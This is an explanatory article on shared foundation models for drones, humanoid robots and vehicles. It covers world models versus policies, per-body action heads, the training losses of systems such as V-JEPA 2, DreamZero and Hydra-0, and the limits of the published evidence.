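# One foundation model for drones, humanoid robots and vehicles: a shared world model with separate action heads

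## What a shared model, a world model and an action head are

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. Robotics researchers have since applied the idea to machines that move. In one version, a single large model learns how the physical world looks and changes, and small interchangeable parts turn its output into commands for a drone, a humanoid robot or a car.

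In robotics, an embodiment is one particular machine, with its sensors, motors and dynamics. A quadcopter with a forward camera is an embodiment. Strictly speaking, the same quadcopter with a heavier battery is a different embodiment, because it accelerates differently.

### From separate software to a shared model

For decades engineers wrote separate software for each machine. Perception code located objects, planning code picked a route, and control code drove the motors. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) gives the typical example of a robot that gets from room A to room B by running A* or Dijkstra's algorithm (two standard ways of finding a shortest path) on a flat map prepared beforehand.

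Little of this carries over to the next product. A floor map is of limited use to a drone that can fly over the furniture, and a car's lane detector is useless to a humanoid in a kitchen. Engineers can reuse methods and code libraries, but they have to redo much of the tuning and testing.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid move from task-specific pipelines toward large learned models. The shared design extends that move to different kinds of machines. One network, the shared model, holds most of the parameters and accounts for most of the training cost, while the parts specific to each machine stay small. For example, the shared model could process camera images from both a delivery van and a warehouse robot.

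A shared model is harder to inspect than the old pipeline, where an engineer could read the list of obstacles that the perception code passed to the planner. A shared model typically passes its machine-specific parts a list of several thousand numbers with no agreed meaning. Many teams keep conventional planners and controllers around the learned parts, so the shared model rarely replaces the old pipeline completely.

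### One cycle from sensor to motor

Suppose a drone is told to fly through a half-open door. Its camera provides an image, and its inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The input adapter is the small part that converts this data into the form the shared model accepts, usually tokens, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. *X-WBC* (2026), a controller for humanoids, shows why each body may need its own adapter. Humanoids differ in the number of joints and the order in which the software lists them, so each robot gets a small encoder that maps its joint readings to one token of standard size.

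Differences in camera layout are a milder version of this problem. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces NavFoM, a network that uses marker tokens to record each camera's viewing angle and each frame's time. These tokens let NavFoM accept one camera or several without a new encoder for each layout.

The shared model turns the tokens, the instruction and some history into an internal state. For the drone, this state has to represent the door, the gap and the way through. The action head converts the state into commands for one embodiment or family of embodiments. A humanoid's action head may output joint positions. NavFoM's output stage produces waypoints (x, y, z, θ), which give a position and a heading, and only drones use the height z.

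A head usually produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands from one pass of the model. *DR-VLA* (2026) applies the same formulation to a four-legged robot and a car. It outputs ten positions over the next second for the robot and eight positions over the next four seconds for the car. Only the length and spacing of the chunk and the number of cameras depend on the body.

The last step is the low-level controller, a fast control loop that turns commands, such as a waypoint half a metre ahead, into motor currents, steering or thrust. On the drone, it repeatedly compares the actual tilt with the desired tilt and adjusts the four rotors. The drone moves, the camera captures a new image, and the cycle starts again.

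Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, separate this loop from training. New observations change the model's next action but not its parameters. A drone that clips the door frame will therefore be no better at flying through doors next time, unless it keeps a usable record of the event or somebody trains the model on the recording and installs the updated model.

Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives enough dimensions to estimate the size of an action head. Each kind of machine has its own output projection, x = Wz + b, where z is the shared model's internal state, x is the action, and W and b are learned numbers. In the 16-billion-parameter version, z has 4,096 entries. For a car, x has nine entries, three for movement and six for rotation. The car's head therefore has about 37,000 parameters, a few millionths of the model's total.

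This tiny head outputs only a change in the car's position and orientation. Nvidia's design deliberately leaves out controller settings, so another system still has to work the steering and brakes. A learned model can also control a robot's motors much more directly. In the humanoid designs that *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025) describes, a low-level action model outputs joint angles or torques at every time step. Heads can also be substantial networks, such as the separate "action experts" in π0 and GR00T N1, two well-known robot models that Gao and colleagues cite.

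### Predicting what happens and choosing what to do

Two different kinds of model can sit in the middle of this cycle, and much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing them up. A world model predicts how observations or states will change, usually given an action:

p(next observation | past observations, action)

A policy maps observations and a goal to an action:

p(action | observations, goal)

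Here p stands for a probability and the vertical bar means "given". The action is an input to the world model and the output of the policy. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* ("Language models are not enough for robots"), a Finnish trade article, reports an example from the start-up General Intuition. When a driver turns the wheel, the car changes direction. A world model predicts that change, while an action model (called a policy here) selects the turn of the wheel.

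Hou and colleagues give a more general form in which the model predicts many steps ahead. It can predict camera images, learned features or physical quantities such as an object's position. They also require the prediction to capture how the future changes under actions relevant to the robot, which excludes many systems that are called world models. A video generator that produces a convincing street scene would fail this requirement if the scene stayed the same whichever way the wheel turned.

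A world model does not choose actions on its own. Gao and colleagues describe one way to choose them, called search, in which the system samples many candidate action sequences, predicts and scores the outcome of each, carries out the start of the best sequence, and then repeats the process with fresh observations. The drone at the door would compare several predicted flights before committing to one. The known weakness is that the search can exploit the model's errors by selecting actions whose results the model overrates. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends having a policy supply the candidates and using the world model to check them.

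The most common large policy today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a model already trained on images and text. Given a picture of a table and the words "put the cup in the sink", a VLA outputs the arm movements. It doesn't have to predict what will happen to the cup. *DiffWAM* (2026) defines VLAs by this feature, as models that learn to generate actions without an explicit objective of predicting future states.

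World-action models combine the two functions by predicting future observations and actions together, such as a robot arm's next movements and video of the cup it will lift. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also applies the label to systems in which prediction is only an auxiliary training task. *Fast-WAM* (2026), for example, learns partly by predicting future images but then runs as a direct policy, without predicting future observations. Whether to call such a system a world model while it is operating seems to me mostly a matter of taste, but the name doesn't imply that it checks consequences before it acts.

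The same network can play either role. Cosmos 3 predicts video when a user supplies the actions, infers the actions when a user supplies the video, and generates both together in policy mode. A system's role therefore depends much more on what it takes in and puts out during use than on its architecture or name.

By that test, the public evidence suggests that many products whose makers describe them as one brain for many robots are shared policies. Video of a robot folding laundry is evidence of a policy. Evidence of a world model would be predicted outcomes for several possible actions, including ones the robot did not take, compared with what happened. A policy may well do something like prediction internally, and Hou and colleagues note that some authors stretch the term "world model" to cover this. But without a way to supply an action and read out its predicted consequence, an outsider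 cannot check the prediction and an engineer cannot use it to block a bad command.

Leading researchers also criticize the term "world model". In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, O'Brien (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who says the term is becoming a buzzword. He uses it only for whatever lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, says it is one of the most overloaded terms in AI.

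As of late 2026, there appears to be no public demonstration of one true world model running a drone, a humanoid and a car. Two published systems each meet part of that description. The first, NavFoM, covers the range of bodies, but it is a policy rather than a world model because it maps images and an instruction to a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about eight million navigation samples from four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. Their real-world trials included humanoids and drones, while the driving results come from benchmarks.

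Cosmos 3 predicts the results of actions, and its action data covers vehicles, robots, moving cameras and human head and hand motion, but not drones. A freely moving camera's path is geometrically similar to a drone's, but it contains no information about rotor limits or wind. Other groups have built shared world models and aircraft world models separately. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) shares one video world model among robots, humans and a humanoid, and the survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several world models made for aircraft.

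### Four degrees of sharing

"The same model" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires two more terms. A checkpoint is a saved set of model parameters, such as the file a carmaker sends to its fleet in an update. Fine-tuning means training a checkpoint further on narrower data, such as recordings from one type of forklift.

The loosest arrangement is shared tools. A company trains its drone model and its car model with the same software and in the same simulator, but the two models share no parameters. They are therefore separate models, though the company may still save a good deal of engineering work.

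With a shared starting point, developers pretrain one model and then fine-tune a separate copy for each machine. For its robot-arm policy, Nvidia fine-tuned Cosmos 3 on DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, and released the result as a separate checkpoint. Once the copies are separate, fixing a problem in one does not fix it in the others.

With a shared checkpoint, different bodies use the same central parameters but have different adapters and heads. X-WBC works this way for humanoids. *Riemann-1.0* (2026), a world-action model, also takes this approach, with one common transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and separate input and output layers for each robot. In *DyPES-VLA* (2026), even the action head is partly shared, with some layers common to all robots and others specific to one robot.

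Separate heads are not strictly necessary. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) instead uses a text prompt to specify which robot the model is controlling and how that robot takes commands. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) uses one large action format for all its robots and masks the slots a given robot does not use. The Unitree G1 humanoid, for example, uses 14 of the 40 hand slots.

The same trained model can perform much better on one robot than on another. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) reports results for one navigation model used without modification on three types of robot. In one simulated setting, it succeeded in 99% of runs on a wheeled robot, 93% on a four-legged robot and 40% on a humanoid.

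The closest form of sharing is a shared running model, in which one live copy controls several machines at once. For example, a warehouse server might steer drones and floor robots over a wireless link. A paper's description of a checkpoint is not enough to tell whether machines share a running model, because that depends on how the checkpoint is deployed. A thousand cars can each run an identical checkpoint on their own computers and keep driving when the network fails.

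The degree of sharing determines both what the developer pays for only once and how far a fault can travel.

| Degree | What the developer pays for once | How far one fault can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Simulator and training software | A simulator error can mislead every model that trains in it |
| Shared starting point | Pretraining | Flaws that survive fine-tuning appear in every copy, and each copy needs its own repair |
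| Shared checkpoint | Pretraining and most later training | One bad update affects every body that installs it |
| Shared running model | The above, plus some of the computers used in operation | One crash, network failure or intrusion can affect all connected machines at the same moment |

Gao and colleagues describe the same trade-off on a smaller scale, within a single robot's software. A shared policy is easier to manage than a library of separate skills, but more of the robot's behaviour depends on the same parameters. When a van and a warehouse robot share a checkpoint, a fault in it can affect both, and one corrected file can fix both, provided that somebody has tested it on each.

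## How one world model learns from different machines

A van and a warehouse robot benefit from sharing a checkpoint only if part of what the model learns from one machine also holds for the other. There is good reason to think it does, because some facts about the world are the same whether the camera is on a bumper or a robot's head. A box that disappears behind a shelf still exists, an unsupported cup falls, and a person walking towards a doorway will probably go through it.

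Commands differ from machine to machine. A van takes a steering angle, while a robot arm takes joint positions or a target for its gripper. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hydra-0* that the same gripper command can produce different joint movements, and different visible motion, on arms with different geometry. A model that receives only the raw command has to learn separately for each arm how commands translate into visible motion.

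Ideally, a shared world model would learn how the physical world behaves from everybody's video, and would need each machine's own logs only to learn how that machine's commands translate into motion. This is attractive because each machine could then supply relatively little data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet video, then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to make its predictions depend on a robot's actions.

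Even with shared parameters, a model could store how cups move near grippers and how they move near hands as two unrelated facts. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) identifies this weakness in ordinary video training, because predicting the rest of one video does not explicitly train a model to represent similar motions alike across scenes and bodies. The paper's proposed method, WATCH, trains across different human videos of the same task, and it substantially raised success rates after further training on robot data.

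### From recordings to a prediction loss

Training begins with recordings as different as web video, which has images but no commands, and robot logs, which also include measured positions and the commands sent to the motors. Developers first cut everything into short clips in a common format. For Hydra-0, Li and colleagues used clips of 81 frames, about five seconds, and threw out those in which almost nothing moved.

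An encoder then compresses each frame into a list of numbers. In V-JEPA 2 this is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each. The predictor receives the compressed frames so far, together with the robot's actions, and outputs a guess at the next compressed frame. Assran and colleagues measure its error with this loss:

L(φ) = (1/T) Σₖ ‖P_φ(a₁…aₖ, s₁…sₖ, z₁…zₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁

Here zₖ is the compressed version of frame k. The action aₖ is the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between frame k and frame k+1, and sₖ is the gripper's measured state at frame k. P_φ is the predictor, with adjustable parameters φ. The double bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. Together, Σₖ and 1/T average these errors over the T predictions in a clip (here, T = 15).

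Suppose a clip shows the gripper pushing a cup to the left, but the model predicts that the cup will stay still. The predicted and actual numbers then differ around the cup, which raises L. The training algorithm adjusts φ to reduce the error, without anyone having to label the cup or write down the laws of friction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, extend this kind of training to more than one sort of body. Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0 from the robotics company Robbyant, learns from robots and from first-person video of human hands:

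L = E_robot[L_video + L_action,robot] + E_human[L_video + L_action,human]

E is the average over clips from the source named beside it. L_video is the error in the predicted frames, and L_action is the error in the predicted actions. Both sources share the same large networks, with separate small parts only for reading and writing actions. To make hands comparable with grippers, the team treats the thumb as one jaw and the four fingers as the other, and measures the gap between them. A developer could in principle add a third term for vans, but LingBot-VA 2.0 covers only two-armed manipulation.

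A model can score well on losses of this kind by copying the current frame, because neighbouring frames look so alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore train LingBot-VA 2.0 to predict up to three further chunks of video as well. In simulated tests at 50 frames per second, a model with this extra task was 29.7 percentage points ahead of the ordinary version after 5,000 training steps. It needed 20,000 steps to match what the ordinary version achieved in 45,000.

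### Pixels or compact features

The encoder determines what the model has to predict. Most video generators keep enough detail to redraw every pixel, while V-JEPA 2 keeps only compact features. Assran and colleagues argue that pixel prediction wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, when the robot needs the path of a moving object.

If the encoder turned every frame into the same numbers, feature predictions would always be correct but useless. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder while it learns to fill in hidden patches of web video. The loss cannot change that copy directly. In the later training on robot data, the encoder stays frozen.

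Video generators usually need a different loss, because one scene can have several futures. If a ball might roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is often a blur between the two. Generators instead learn to turn random noise into one possible future. LingBot-VA 2.0, Hydra-0 and DreamZero, an Nvidia model described below, all use a version of this loss, called flow matching:

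L_video = E‖v_θ(m, s, history) − (z − ε)‖², where m = (1 − s)ε + sz

Here z is the true next piece of video in compressed form, and ε is random noise of the same size. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of z and ε in the mixture m. The network v_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, receives the mixture and the history, and should output z − ε, the direction from the noise to the true video. The squared double bars add up the squared differences between the network's output and z − ε, and E averages over clips, noise and values of s. In use, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a picture.

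Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real robot arm, using an early version of Nvidia's Cosmos as the video generator. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics card, while Cosmos took four minutes and examined only a tenth as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and Cosmos never did. Both grasped a box in only 20% of trials. The speed difference is convincing, but the difference in success rates is harder to interpret because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from, each result rests on ten trials, and the researchers had to adapt Cosmos to robot control themselves.

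*EgoWAM* (2026) contains a cleaner comparison, between variants that share the same main network and action head and differ only in what they predict about the world. Training on several bodies instead of one raised success at picking up an object from 3% to 28% for the variant that predicts features, from 6% to 17% for the one that predicts pixels, and from 2% to 9% for one that predicts only actions. These figures come from simulated tests, which reproduce the paper's main findings and agree with its real-world results. They are also some of the better evidence for the shared design, because the extra bodies helped most when the model had to predict the world as well as act in it. Very fine manipulation still failed with every method.

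As a compromise, the encoder of LingBot-VA 2.0 retains enough information to reconstruct the image, while a second loss pulls its outputs towards the features of an existing vision model. Zhang and colleagues tested this encoder by training two small models that differed only in their encoders. It raised average success on 50 simulated tasks from 78.0% to 86.6%, and on harder versions of the tasks from 76.0% to 83.1%.

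So the evidence leans towards predicting features, or at least towards using encoders that do more than reconstruct pixels. Pixel prediction still has practical advantages, because developers can start from existing large video generators and engineers can watch what the model predicted.

### Recovering actions from video

An inverse dynamics model does the reverse of a world model and recovers the action that links two observations:

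p(action | earlier observation, later observation)

If the gripper is two centimetres lower in the second frame, the model should output the command that lowers it by two centimetres. Developers can train it on robot logs even when the robot failed at its task, because a failed grasp links a command to a movement just as well as a successful one.

Most web video comes with no commands to learn from. Latent actions are a way around this. A latent action is a short list of numbers that a model infers from two neighbouring frames to describe what changed between them. LingBot-VA 2.0 learns them with two networks:

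ℓₜ = q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = Kₜzₜ + δₜ

The first network, q, takes the compressed frames zₜ and zₜ₊₁ and produces the latent action ℓₜ. The second network receives only zₜ and ℓₜ and produces ẑₜ₊₁, a prediction of the later frame. It uses these inputs to compute Kₜ, which moves information from one part of the picture to another, and δₜ, which adds whatever this movement cannot account for, such as an object that comes into view from behind a door. The training loss is the squared difference between ẑₜ₊₁ and the true zₜ₊₁, plus a matching term for reconstructing the earlier frame from the later one.

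Because ℓₜ is much smaller than a frame, the first network can't copy the whole next frame into it and has to encode the change compactly. When a hand lifts a cup, a good latent action would represent something like "upwards, while holding".

Motors cannot execute latent actions directly, so the developer needs some real logs to connect them with each machine's controls. The loss also cannot separate changes the agent caused from other changes in the scene. This matters little in a video of two hands at a table, but probably a great deal in dashcam footage, where most of what moves is other traffic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their latent actions come from passive video and suggest that interaction data could sharpen them.

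### Planning with imagined actions

The most direct use of a world model is the search described earlier. Assran and colleagues give V-JEPA 2 a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in its new position, and score each candidate sequence of actions by how close its predicted outcome comes to that picture:

score(a₁…a_H) = ‖P_φ(a₁…a_H; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. s and z describe the current state of the gripper and the scene, and z_goal is the compressed goal picture. Lower scores are better. The planner draws 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. It plans again after every action.

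The team tried this on two robot arms in laboratories not in the training data. V-JEPA 2 completed pick-and-place tasks in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. Octo, an older VLA that the team had also trained on the robot recordings, succeeded in 15% and 10%. These are good results for so little robot data, but the robot had considerable help from two intermediate goal pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination.

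The model's predictions can be rough. In one diagnostic test, the researchers checked which action it would choose to reproduce a recorded movement. It picked the right direction but only about half the distance. Frequent replanning corrects such errors for a robot arm at a table, which can stop and wait 16 seconds for its next instruction, but a drone or a van cannot pause like this.

### Predicting video and actions together

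A world-action model avoids the search. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built DreamZero, which splits the problem into two parts but trains one network to do both:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor predicts what the next second or two will look like if the robot follows the instruction. The second, inverse dynamics, infers the actions that would produce that video. Both factors also use the robot's measured joint positions. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and starts from Wan2.1, an existing video generator. The main version then trained on about 500 hours of recordings from the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 places such as homes, shops and offices.

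In new surroundings with new objects, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps in tasks it had seen during training. The best competing VLA reached 27.4%, despite earlier training on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the best competing VLA 16.3%. These scores include partial progress. On a second robot, a single Franka arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of them.

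Either the prediction loss or a better starting point could explain much of the gap between DreamZero and the VLAs. DreamZero started from a generator trained on web video, while the VLAs started from models trained mainly on still images and text. The generator's size also mattered. After the same short training, a version with 5 billion parameters scored 21% on simple tasks, while the full-sized one scored 50%.

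DreamZero is also only indirect evidence for one model across many bodies, because Ye and colleagues trained it separately for each robot. They ran a small test of transfer using video that contained no commands. Twenty minutes of video of another two-armed robot performing nine unfamiliar tasks raised the AgiBot's progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%, and 12 minutes of video of humans doing them raised it to 54.3%. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so either gain alone could be due to chance, but a real effect is more likely because two different sources produced similar gains. In another experiment, 30 minutes of recordings were enough to adapt the model to a new robot, although both robots had two arms and similar grippers.

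Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then followed. Engineers can see the mistake in the video, which helps them diagnose the failure, but a bad prediction leads directly to a bad movement.

A more basic limitation of the formula above is that the video prediction does not take a proposed action as input. DreamZero therefore predicts what will happen when it follows the instruction, and it offers no direct way to compare braking with swerving. In the later training of LingBot-VA 2.0, the video network also learns to predict the next frames from the action the robot is currently carrying out, which makes it a world model in the strict sense. LingBot-VA 2.0 uses this ability to prepare the next movement while the current one is still under way, rather than to compare alternatives.

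LingBot-VA 2.0 has about 15.3 billion parameters, of which roughly 2.5 billion are active for each token. Its training data includes web images and video, as well as thousands of hours each of robot recordings and first-person human video. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 93.6%, compared with 92.2% for the first LingBot-VA and 79.8% for the VLA π0.5. All three first trained on 27,500 demonstrations from the benchmark. The small gain over the first LingBot-VA suggests that the benchmark has little room left to show improvement. On real robots, the team reports the best overall results in four tasks, including sorting fruit and tidying a drawer, after 20 demonstrations of each.

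### Pixel motion as a common input

Hydra-0, also from Nvidia, handles incompatible commands by removing them from the model's input. A conventional physics simulator first calculates how a command will move the robot's body. Software then marks points on the robot's visible surface and calculates where each will appear in the camera image over the next few seconds. The video model receives these paths, which Li and colleagues call action flow. This makes the input much the same whether a path belongs to a steel gripper or a human thumb.

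The video model then only has to predict what happens to everything else, such as the cloth a gripper is pulling. For training videos without commands, tracking software extracts the paths from the footage. This let the team combine about 2,200 hours of video from single arms, two-armed robots, hand-held grippers and human hands, including about six minutes from a humanoid but none from vehicles or aircraft.

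Li and colleagues tested the models on 100 unseen clips from each of five collections. They measured how far the robot and the objects in the predicted video were from their true positions, and a separate AI model rated how realistic each video looked. The averages separate three things that are easy to confuse:

| Video model and input | Error in robot's motion (pixels) | Error in objects' motion (pixels) | Realism (1 to 5) |
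|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-Move, guided by motion paths, without this robot training | 4.67 | 21.53 | 3.71 |
| Cosmos 2.5 with ordinary gripper commands | 34.28 | 13.23 | 3.88 |
| Cosmos 2.5 with action flow | 13.80 | 6.27 | 3.83 |
| Wan2.2 with action flow (best version) | 3.29 | 5.27 | 4.23 |

Action flow reduces robot-motion error by about 60% when both sides of the comparison use the same video generator, Cosmos 2.5. The paper's headline figure is a 90.4% reduction, from 34.28 to 3.29 pixels, but it compares two different video generators, so the 60% figure is a fairer measure of action flow.

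Before seeing any data from six new tasks, the model also predicted all of them better than a version that hadn't been trained on the mixed collection. When it was then trained on data from those tasks, most of the improvement came from the first fifth of the data. The comparison version had no robot training at all, so these results don't show that the variety of bodies in the mixed collection was what helped.

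Hydra-0 can also run in reverse, predicting a suitable robot movement from an object's desired motion, taken from a video of a person. An action head then turns that movement into commands. The only evidence so far is one demonstration of a robot bending a flexible pipe.

### Simulation for training and testing

Developers can also use a world model in place of the real world to train or test other systems. *AnyWorld* (2026) describes a model that separates an interaction into the action, the camera and the body, and can then redraw a human's movements as a robot's. The generated video improved a VLA in simulation and on a physical IRON humanoid.

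To test Hydra-0, Li and colleagues recorded five robot policies on six tasks, with ten runs of each combination. Hydra-0 predicted a video of each run from the first image and the recorded motion of the gripper. A person then judged whether the predicted video ended in success, without knowing which policy was which. The predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by 5.7 percentage points on average. The predicted rates also ranked the five policies correctly.

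This result is impressive, but the test was narrower than it may seem. The recordings already contained every correction the policy had made in response to what it saw, so Hydra-0 only had to predict the consequences. In a complete test, the policy would choose its next move from the predicted images, and a small visual error could make it choose the wrong one. The "actual" results also came from a simulated benchmark, RoboLab. For real robots, the paper has only a few examples of cloth folding.

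### Where the predictions go wrong

Realistic video can contain wrong physics. In the Hydra-0 tests, Wan-Move placed the robot within about five pixels of its true position but the objects more than 21 pixels away from theirs. The arm moved correctly, but the cloth did not follow it properly. A viewer or an AI judge may not notice the error because the misplaced cloth still looks realistic.

A second problem is that a world model can respond too weakly to the action. With ordinary gripper commands, Cosmos 2.5 produced videos that looked about as realistic as those from its action-flow version, but the robot was on average 34 pixels from where the command should have put it. One likely cause is the training data. If nearly every recording of a hand near a cup ends with the hand lifting the cup, a model can predict the lift without using the command. Planning with such a model would be dangerous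 because it would predict success for almost any action. Recordings of failures and aimless play should help, since they show similar scenes leading to different outcomes.

Camera position can also weaken the response. V-JEPA 2 has to infer from the image alone which way is "forward" for the robot, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

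Force and contact are largely missing from video. A camera can show fingers around a cup, but not whether they are squeezing hard enough to hold it. Li and colleagues report that predicted videos can leave it unclear whether the robot has secured an object, and that grasps can be off by centimetres. They suggest adding depth, touch and force sensors. Vision alone is sometimes enough. LingBot-VA 2.0 picked up a thin chip without touch sensors in a demonstration, but the demonstration did not measure how often it succeeds. Vehicles have a similar problem, because a wet road and an icy one can look alike.

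Errors also accumulate when a model builds each prediction on the last. The V-JEPA 2 team added a second loss that makes the model predict from its own output for two steps, which reduces the drift but does not remove it. DreamZero and LingBot-VA 2.0 replace predicted frames with real ones as soon as the camera supplies them, which for DreamZero is after each 1.6-second chunk. Zhang and colleagues explain that without real frames, the video model tends to produce smooth continuations, so it carries on with its predicted sequence and stops reacting to events. Real frames solve this for moment-to-moment control, but they cannot help a van judge an overtaking manoeuvre ten seconds ahead, because those frames don't exist yet.

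The systems' developers produced all of these measurements and chose the tasks and baselines. Independent tests of physical accuracy would be stronger evidence.

### The missing test with cars and drones

The experiments above transfer knowledge between arms, grippers and hands. Transferring it to cars and aircraft is a much larger step. Action flow, for example, depends on seeing the machine's own body, but a forward camera on a car or drone shows little or none of it. Instead, the whole image shifts as the vehicle moves. Li and colleagues began to address this with a camera on a robot's wrist, by converting the camera's motion into paths across the image. They show a one-second example and leave systematic tests to future work.

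*Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) describes a single world model that generates video of robot manipulation, driving and indoor navigation, so one network can evidently model all three. Its sample videos cannot show whether training on driving data made the manipulation predictions better or slightly worse.

A brief search found no experiment in which driving or flight data improved a world model for manipulation, but one may exist, so the question remains open. To test driving data, a team could train two world models on the same manipulation data, adding driving recordings to one and an equal amount of general web video to the other. If the model trained with driving recordings better predicted how objects move in unseen manipulation clips, the advantage would come from the driving data. Without the web video as a control, the gain might come from training on more video of any kind.

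Driving footage seems most likely to help the model learn about people, occlusion and camera motion, which all appear in it often. It seems least likely to help with grasping, because cars normally touch only the road.

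## How the shared model sends commands to different bodies

A shared model learns from recordings of all the machines, but its output must become different commands for different machines. Developers can choose between several interfaces for this last step, which differ mainly in how much of the step the machines share.

### One pedestrian, three machines

Suppose a van, a humanoid and a drone run the same shared model, and each is moving along a straight path two metres wide. Twelve metres ahead, and two metres to the left of the path's centre, a person starts walking across at one metre per second. The shared prediction is the same for all three machines:

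person at time t = (12, 2 − t)

The first number is the distance ahead of the machine's starting point and the second is the distance to the left of the centre. Distances are in metres and t is in seconds. The person will therefore be in the path from t = 1 to t = 3. A real shared model would hold this prediction in its internal state rather than as a formula.

The right response depends on the machine's speed. The van is moving at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and would reach the person in 1.5 seconds, so it has to brake. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, which is 8 metres for the van if a = 4 m/s². The drone, flying at head height at 5 metres per second, would reach the person in 2.4 seconds and also has to stop. The humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and would take 12 seconds, by which time the person will have gone, so it can keep walking.

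| Machine | What the command contains | Command sent | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Acceleration (m/s²), steering angle (rad) | (−4, 0) | −8 to 3; ±0.6 |
| Humanoid | Forward speed (m/s), sideways speed (m/s), turning rate (rad/s) | (1, 0, 0) | −0.6 to 1.2; ±0.4; ±1.0 |
| Drone | Forward, sideways and vertical speed (m/s), turning rate (rad/s) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | ±10; ±10; −2 to 4; ±1.5 |

The humanoid's limits are the speed command ranges that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *H-Zero* to train one walking controller for several humanoids. The limits for the van and the drone are only illustrative.

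The commands differ in length and units, and the same numbers have different effects on different machines. A row of zeros makes the drone hover and the humanoid stop. For the van, zeros mean no acceleration and no steering, so it would keep moving at 8 metres per second and hit the person. An engineer who fills missing values with zeros as a safe default has to know which machine will receive them.

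Each machine then needs its own low-level controller. H-Zero's controller turns the three speeds into targets for 12 leg joints. A drone slows down by tilting backwards, and a tilt of about 17 degrees decelerates it at 3 m/s².

### A separate head for each body

The most direct interface gives every body its own small input and output networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a family of policies called HPT this way in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*. An input adapter, called a stem, converts one body's camera images into 16 tokens and its joint readings into another 16. The trunk, a transformer that all bodies share, processes the tokens, and a head converts the result into actions. The largest trunk has 1.1 billion parameters.

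Training adds up the losses from K datasets:

L_total = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K, where Lₖ = L(stemₖ, trunk, headₖ; Dₖ)

Dₖ is the dataset for body k, and Lₖ measures how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones. The trunk appears in every term, but each stem and head appears in only one. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, follow from this:

gradient for the trunk = Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂trunk

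gradient for head k = ∂Lₖ/∂headₖ

Each training step changes the trunk, but it changes a stem or head only when the batch includes that part's data. In the pedestrian example, training on a recording of the van braking would change the trunk, and through it the behaviour of all three machines, but would not change the drone's head.

With a plain sum, a body that supplies most of the recordings also has most of the influence on the trunk. Bodies can also learn at different speeds. Lin and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each robot's loss by a weight that depends on how badly the robot is doing:

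wᵢ = 1 − (Rᵢ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min + ε)

Rᵢ is the average reward that robot i earns in simulation, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest of these averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The worst robot gets a weight of 1 and the best a weight close to 0.

To add a body to HPT, Wang and colleagues train a new stem and head from scratch and keep the trunk frozen. This takes little compute and doesn't affect the machines that already use the trunk. However, a frozen trunk can't learn anything from the new machine. This probably matters little for another robot arm, but a trunk trained mostly on tabletop tasks may not represent what a drone needs. In their tests, which involved manipulation, pretraining improved performance on unseen tasks by more than 20%.

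In Nvidia's GR00T, by contrast, different bodies share most of what people call the action head. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a VLA for robot arms and humanoids with 2.2 billion parameters, of which 1.34 billion belong to a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction. A second network, a diffusion transformer, starts from random noise and refines it in four steps into a chunk of 16 actions. All bodies use the same diffusion transformer, but each needs its own encoder for joint readings, decoder for the output and small encoder for actions. Each body needs the action encoder because the unfinished actions go back into the transformer at every step. A world model with separate parts for each body would need a similar action encoder, because commands are part of its input.

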